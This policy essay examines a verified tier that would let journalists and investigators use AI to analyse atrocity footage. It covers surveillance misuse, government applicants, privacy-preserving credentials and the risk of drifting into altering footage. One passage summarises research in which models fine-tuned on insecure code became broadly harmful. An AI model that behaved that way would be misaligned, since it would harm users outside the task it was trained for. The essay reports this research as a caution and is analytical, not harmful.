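Tier designers can learn more from how the cases came to light. Flock and its competitors emphasise their internal safeguards, but internal investigations were first to uncover only a few of the cases. Most emerged after victims complained. In Milwaukee, the victims entered their plate numbers on a website that collects published search records and found that an officer had allegedly looked them up nearly 180 times in two months. Reporters found several other cases by spotting odd patterns in public logs.

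The logs contained the evidence, but often nobody at the department had examined them. Common Dreams reports that in Norfolk, Virginia, three generic terms made up nearly a third of the reasons officers gave for about 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la". A case-number field in a footage tier would be just as weak a safeguard if the software accepted any entry and no reviewer read the entries.

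Software should therefore check that the case exists and alert a reviewer when someone keeps searching for the same person. Such checks can work. An audit in Little Rock, Arkansas, caught an officer who had searched for his ex-girlfriend 28 times in 10 days. An outside auditor should also read a random sample of searches, since a department may be slow to accuse its own staff.

Victims would find it harder to help than they did in Milwaukee. A driver knows her plate number, but the woman on the balcony doesn't know that anyone has filmed her, and she couldn't recognize the video from a log of file hashes. Perpetrators could also use a published, searchable log to find out which videos an investigator was studying.

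One search may be enough to do harm. A police officer in San Jose, California, used his personal phone to search Flock for a vehicle and sent the result to his cousin, a domestic violence suspect, who then tracked down his accuser, according to Putman (2026), in *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect*. As with the Bryant crash photographs, an authorised person shared material from a phone. An alert for repeated searches could miss a single search like this one. Requiring a second person's approval might catch it, and giving only the street in the answer would leave less to pass on.

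### Governments that qualify as investigators

An employer can usually discipline a user who misuses a tool, but that safeguard fails when the employer is a government agency that wants to identify people at a protest.

The usual argument for allowing analysis, that the user already has the footage, is also weak here. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes checkpoints in Iran during the crackdown of January 2026, where guards searched phones and detained people who had footage of protests. Police who seize a phone also have its footage, but they may lack the time to find every face and street in ten thousand clips, and an AI tier would do that work for them.

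Some agencies in democracies would also pass an identity check. In July 2026, a privacy group and three people who had observed immigration enforcement sued the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), alleging that its agents used face recognition and plate readers to identify observers and retaliate against them (Government Executive, *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents*, 2026). Agents allegedly addressed observers by name, or drove to the homes of observers who were following them by car.

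One of the three says she lost her trusted-traveller status three days after following an agent, and that she has stopped observing. The agency that runs the traveller scheme denies revoking anyone's membership for exercising free speech. DHS didn't answer questions about its policy on using face recognition on observers.

The history of DHS's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, suggests how approval for one purpose can spread to others. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation, according to Vanderbilt Law School. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have since used the app while detaining protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, and that it draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion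 face images. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that ICE has used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. DHS says it strictly limits access and use.

A company might approve an agency to investigate child abuse, which is about as good a purpose as any applicant could give, and find it running the same searches on a crowd the next year.

Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in 2023 and compared his face with a database of more than 600,000. The match led to a criminal investigation that was later dropped. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* reports that the regulator ruled the comparison unlawful. The group, which announced the decision in July 2026, had filed the complaint and is not a neutral source. Police had begun using the technology in 2020, years before the ruling, and the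 man learned of the comparison only because he had exercised his legal right to see his data.

An AI company should approve a particular war-crimes unit for a particular case, and never a whole interior ministry. It could require authorisation from a court or an independent prosecutor, and refuse requests to search footage of protests for participants. It should also publish the names of the government bodies it approves, so that local lawyers could warn the company about a unit with a bad record. Unlike naming individual investigators, this would not endanger anyone.

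A government could still set up a harmless-sounding research institute, or pressure a real one into sharing its access. It may also have its own tools and databases, as DHS does, so denying it an AI tier wouldn't necessarily stop the searches. The denial would matter more to a poorer government without them.

### Who would be left out?

The people who have the most trouble proving who they are may have the best footage. An exile's passport may have expired, and renewing it could mean visiting the embassy of the government she fled. A local reporter who publishes without a byline for safety may have no public record of her work. A four-person archive may have avoided registering as an organisation because officials read the register.

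Average error rates can hide this. In the earlier applicant example, the check wrongly rejected 980 of 9,800 legitimate applicants, or 10%. Suppose 8,400 of them had staff jobs and 1,400 were freelancers, exiles or members of small groups. If the check rejected 5% of those with staff jobs and 40% of the others, it would turn away 420 and 560 people. The average would still be 10%, but the smaller group would make up one-seventh of the legitimate applicants and 57% of those wrongly rejected.

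Existing schemes have published too little data to show whether gaps like this exist. Jihadology gives no refusal figures, and the EU's scheme for vetted researchers had granted no approvals by mid-September, which is evidence of delay more than bias. But delay could still disadvantage freelancers with a story to sell, because salaried academics can wait much longer.

WITNESS has raised the possibility, discussed in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, that a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their footage can carry verified information about its origin. A government that refuses press cards to critical reporters could also refuse to register them, and an AI company that accepted only registered journalists would then exclude them too.

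References can also be unreliable. Alimardani and Rigot report that a human-rights defender from Tigray, in Ethiopia, told interviewers that people edited pictures and videos and tried to fabricate evidence against her. A reviewer who searched for her name online might find the smears first.

Sponsors, especially press-freedom groups that already know reporters in exile, would help some of these people. The company should also publish its rejection rates by country and type of applicant, merging small groups so that nobody can work out who applied.

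A sponsor can vouch only for people it knows, so some witnesses will always be outside the tier and depend on what the ordinary service allows. A company with a tier might stop trying to reduce over-refusal for everyone else, because staff could tell a shopkeeper whose question the system had blocked to get verified. Low-risk analysis should stay open to people outside the tier, and the company should keep measuring how often it refuses them.

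### A list of people who handle atrocity evidence

A hostile government could use a register of approved users to identify which of its citizens were investigating it. Request logs would be worse, since they could show which massacre each person was working on and when. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that large stores of personal data attract both police who can seize them and thieves who pose as police to get them.

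WITNESS has studied a similar problem with Content Credentials, signed records attached to a picture or video that show where the file came from and how people have edited it. The records follow a technical standard called C2PA. WITNESS supports the technology, but its 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, uses seven scenarios to explore how it could expose people.

Techdirt retells a scenario in which a documentary maker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group abroad, but the file still contains her name.

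In a second scenario, a team is documenting war crimes. Their organisation keeps its name out of footage from the conflict zone, but the file still identifies the editing tool. The organisation uses the same tool to openly sign its work from safer countries. So few people use that tool in the conflict zone that a government can work out who sent the footage.

These cases are invented, so they show how exposure could happen but not how often it does. The second applies closely to a footage tier. If only three groups in a country could use an AI tool to find camera positions, and a report contained that kind of analysis, the police would need to search only three offices.

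### Proving a job without giving a name

The simplest protection is data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal data a task requires and deleting it when the task is done. After checking a passport, for example, the company could keep only the result and an expiry date and delete the scan, so that nobody could later steal or subpoena it.

Third-party attestation goes further by having a press-freedom group check the reporter and tell the AI company that she is a working journalist, without passing on her name. The group still has a list of names, so the risk moves to an organisation that may have weaker security and fewer lawyers. Using several groups in different countries would at least reduce the number of people exposed by one break-in or court order.

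The reporter would need a digital credential, a statement that the group signs and the company's computers can check. An ordinary credential contains a serial number or public key that stays the same each time she uses it, so the company can link her visits even without knowing her name. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares ways to prevent such links for people who sign photographs and video. The table adapts the comparison to someone logging in to an AI service.

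| Credential | Could the company link her visits through it? | Could the issuing group recognise it as hers? |
|---|---|---|
| The same certificate every time | Yes | Yes |
| A new certificate each time | No | Yes |
| BBS signature | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No |

The group uses a BBS signature to sign a set of facts, such as the reporter's name, her profession and the date her approval ends. Her device then produces a proof that reveals only the facts she chooses, perhaps just her profession and the end date. Each proof looks different, so neither the company nor the group can identify her from it.

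A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The reporter would use one to prove that a trusted group had issued her a valid certificate, while keeping the certificate's serial number and key hidden.

Paquin has built prototypes of both methods. The current C2PA standard doesn't support BBS signatures, and existing software would need changes to check the zero-knowledge version. An AI company designing its own login would have more freedom but would still have to handle lost phones and credentials that need cancelling.

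The larger problem is that complete anonymity would protect a stalker as well as a reporter. If the company couldn't link a user's visits, it wouldn't notice that one person had searched for the same woman 28 times, and a banned user could return with a new proof. A reasonable compromise is a pseudonym that stays the same within the service, so that the company could spot patterns and ban the pseudonym without knowing the user's name.

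Pseudonymous users become easier to identify over time. A user who always uploads footage from one valley, at hours that suit one time zone, may be easy to identify even if the company never asks for a name. A payment card or internet address could reveal her sooner. For the riskiest searches, someone probably has to be able to trace users, and it seems better for the press-freedom group to do this, under conditions agreed in advance, than for the AI company to do it. However, a court could still order the group to identify a user in breach of those conditions.

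### Making a model more permissive

Some ways of widening permissions could weaken a model that everyone shares. A company has roughly three options.

| Method | What changes | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy switch | The rules the system applies in an approved session | The company turns it on for the wrong account |
| New classifier threshold | The score at which a filter blocks something | Other harmful material below the new cut-off gets through too |
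| Separately trained model | The model's own parameters | Training changes behaviour that nobody meant to change |

A policy switch is the easiest change to reverse, because the model stays the same and the ordinary rules return when the session ends. Moving a threshold is nearly as easy to undo, but cruder. If a company raises the cut-off for gore so that a pathologist can upload pictures of wounds, the filter will also let through some pictures that another user posted to humiliate the dead.

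Training a separate model might be necessary if the ordinary one keeps refusing regardless of its instructions, but it is also the hardest option to check. Research published in 2025 and 2026 found that narrow training can have much wider effects. In one set of experiments, models trained only to write insecure computer code, without warning the user, sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

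A model trained to discuss violent injuries might therefore become careless with other requests, such as a request to threaten someone. Including the professional setting in each training example could reduce this risk, but the evidence for this comes from code and may not hold for photographs. After every round of training, the company would need to repeat all its safety tests, including those unrelated to violence.

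A second model would also have to be secured, and the outsiders who gained access to Mythos did so partly by guessing where Anthropic kept it. If the company instead trained its main model on the professional examples, any damage would affect every user. A switch should be enough for most work on the market video. The filters for child sexual abuse material should run separately, so that neither the switch nor a new threshold affects them.

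### From analysing footage to altering it

Permission to analyse footage could gradually become permission to alter it. An investigator might ask a model to brighten a dark frame, then to sharpen a badge on a soldier's sleeve, and the model may add stitching the camera never recorded. Next she might ask it to fill in a missing corner, or show the scene from the other side of the street. Each step looks small, but the result is a realistic picture of something nobody filmed.

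Alimardani and Rigot, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, describe several cases, including one from April 2024 in which somebody used AI to give a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. People then shared the picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. An investigator traced the original, but the altered copy kept circulating.

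Two years later a commentator posted an AI-generated image of Tehran streets soaked in blood and said it showed the killing of protesters that January. Fact-checkers showed that the image was fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the Iranian government, which could use one fake to dismiss all the evidence. Some of the real evidence was much less dramatic. People in Shiraz had photographed blood on a pavement with phones pointed at the ground, because guards might have noticed a phone held higher.

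Deniers can cast doubt on real images just by calling them fake. After US strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Iranian authorities said around 170 people had died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that a false image or accusation only has to create an "interval of doubt", since the correction arrives after many people have made up their minds.

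Their article argues from cases and doesn't measure how many people stopped believing real evidence. The Minab case also suggests that denial would continue even if no AI service produced another picture. But the Al-Shifa picture closely matches the danger in a footage tier, because someone realistically altered a real photograph of a victim.

An honest investigator could also cause harm. If she published the sharpened badge, the soldier's commander could truthfully say that AI had altered the picture, and many people would take that to mean the whole video was fake. She should treat a sharpened copy as a lead at most, keep it out of published reports, and work from the original when describing what the frame shows.

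False analysis can also create doubt. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) includes an image that purports to be a heatmap analysis of a photograph taken in Iran. Such an image can look scientific to someone who doesn't know how it was made. If a verified user claimed that an approved tool had found signs of forgery in the market video, the word "approved" would make the claim more persuasive. The tier's rules should forbid people from presenting their approval as an endorsement of their findings.

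If the tier excluded generation, including realistic changes to supplied footage, approved users could not get such fakes from the company, though a propagandist could still make them with another generator. Alimardani and Rigot put more weight on protecting real footage from the start. They recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses record and encrypt evidence and control the identifying data attached to it.

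### Would refused users go somewhere worse?

Supporters of wider permissions can reply that refusals also carry risks. An investigator who is refused may upload the market video to a free app that keeps her files, or run a model on her own computer, where no AI company would notice misuse. A verified tier at least gives someone the chance to monitor how the model is used.

This is a good argument when the task is describing injuries or translating, but it supports letting everyone analyse footage more than it supports a verified tier. A pathologist should be able to get a wound described without passing a passport check or resorting to an unknown app.

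The argument is weaker for finding a camera position or searching thousands of hours of video. A militia that the company refuses may end up with a less accurate tool. The delay could give a witness time to leave, but the tool could also lead the militia to the wrong flat. If the militia did get into the tier, supervision would help only if someone read the logs, which apparently didn't happen with "la la la la" in Norfolk.

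Nobody can tell how much harm refusals do without knowing what rejected applicants do next. A company could ask them three months later which tool they used instead, whether it worked and where the footage is now. If most had joined a group with its own computers and access logs, the refusals would have done little harm, but if most had uploaded witnesses' voices to the first free app they found, the company would have a strong reason to approve more applicants.
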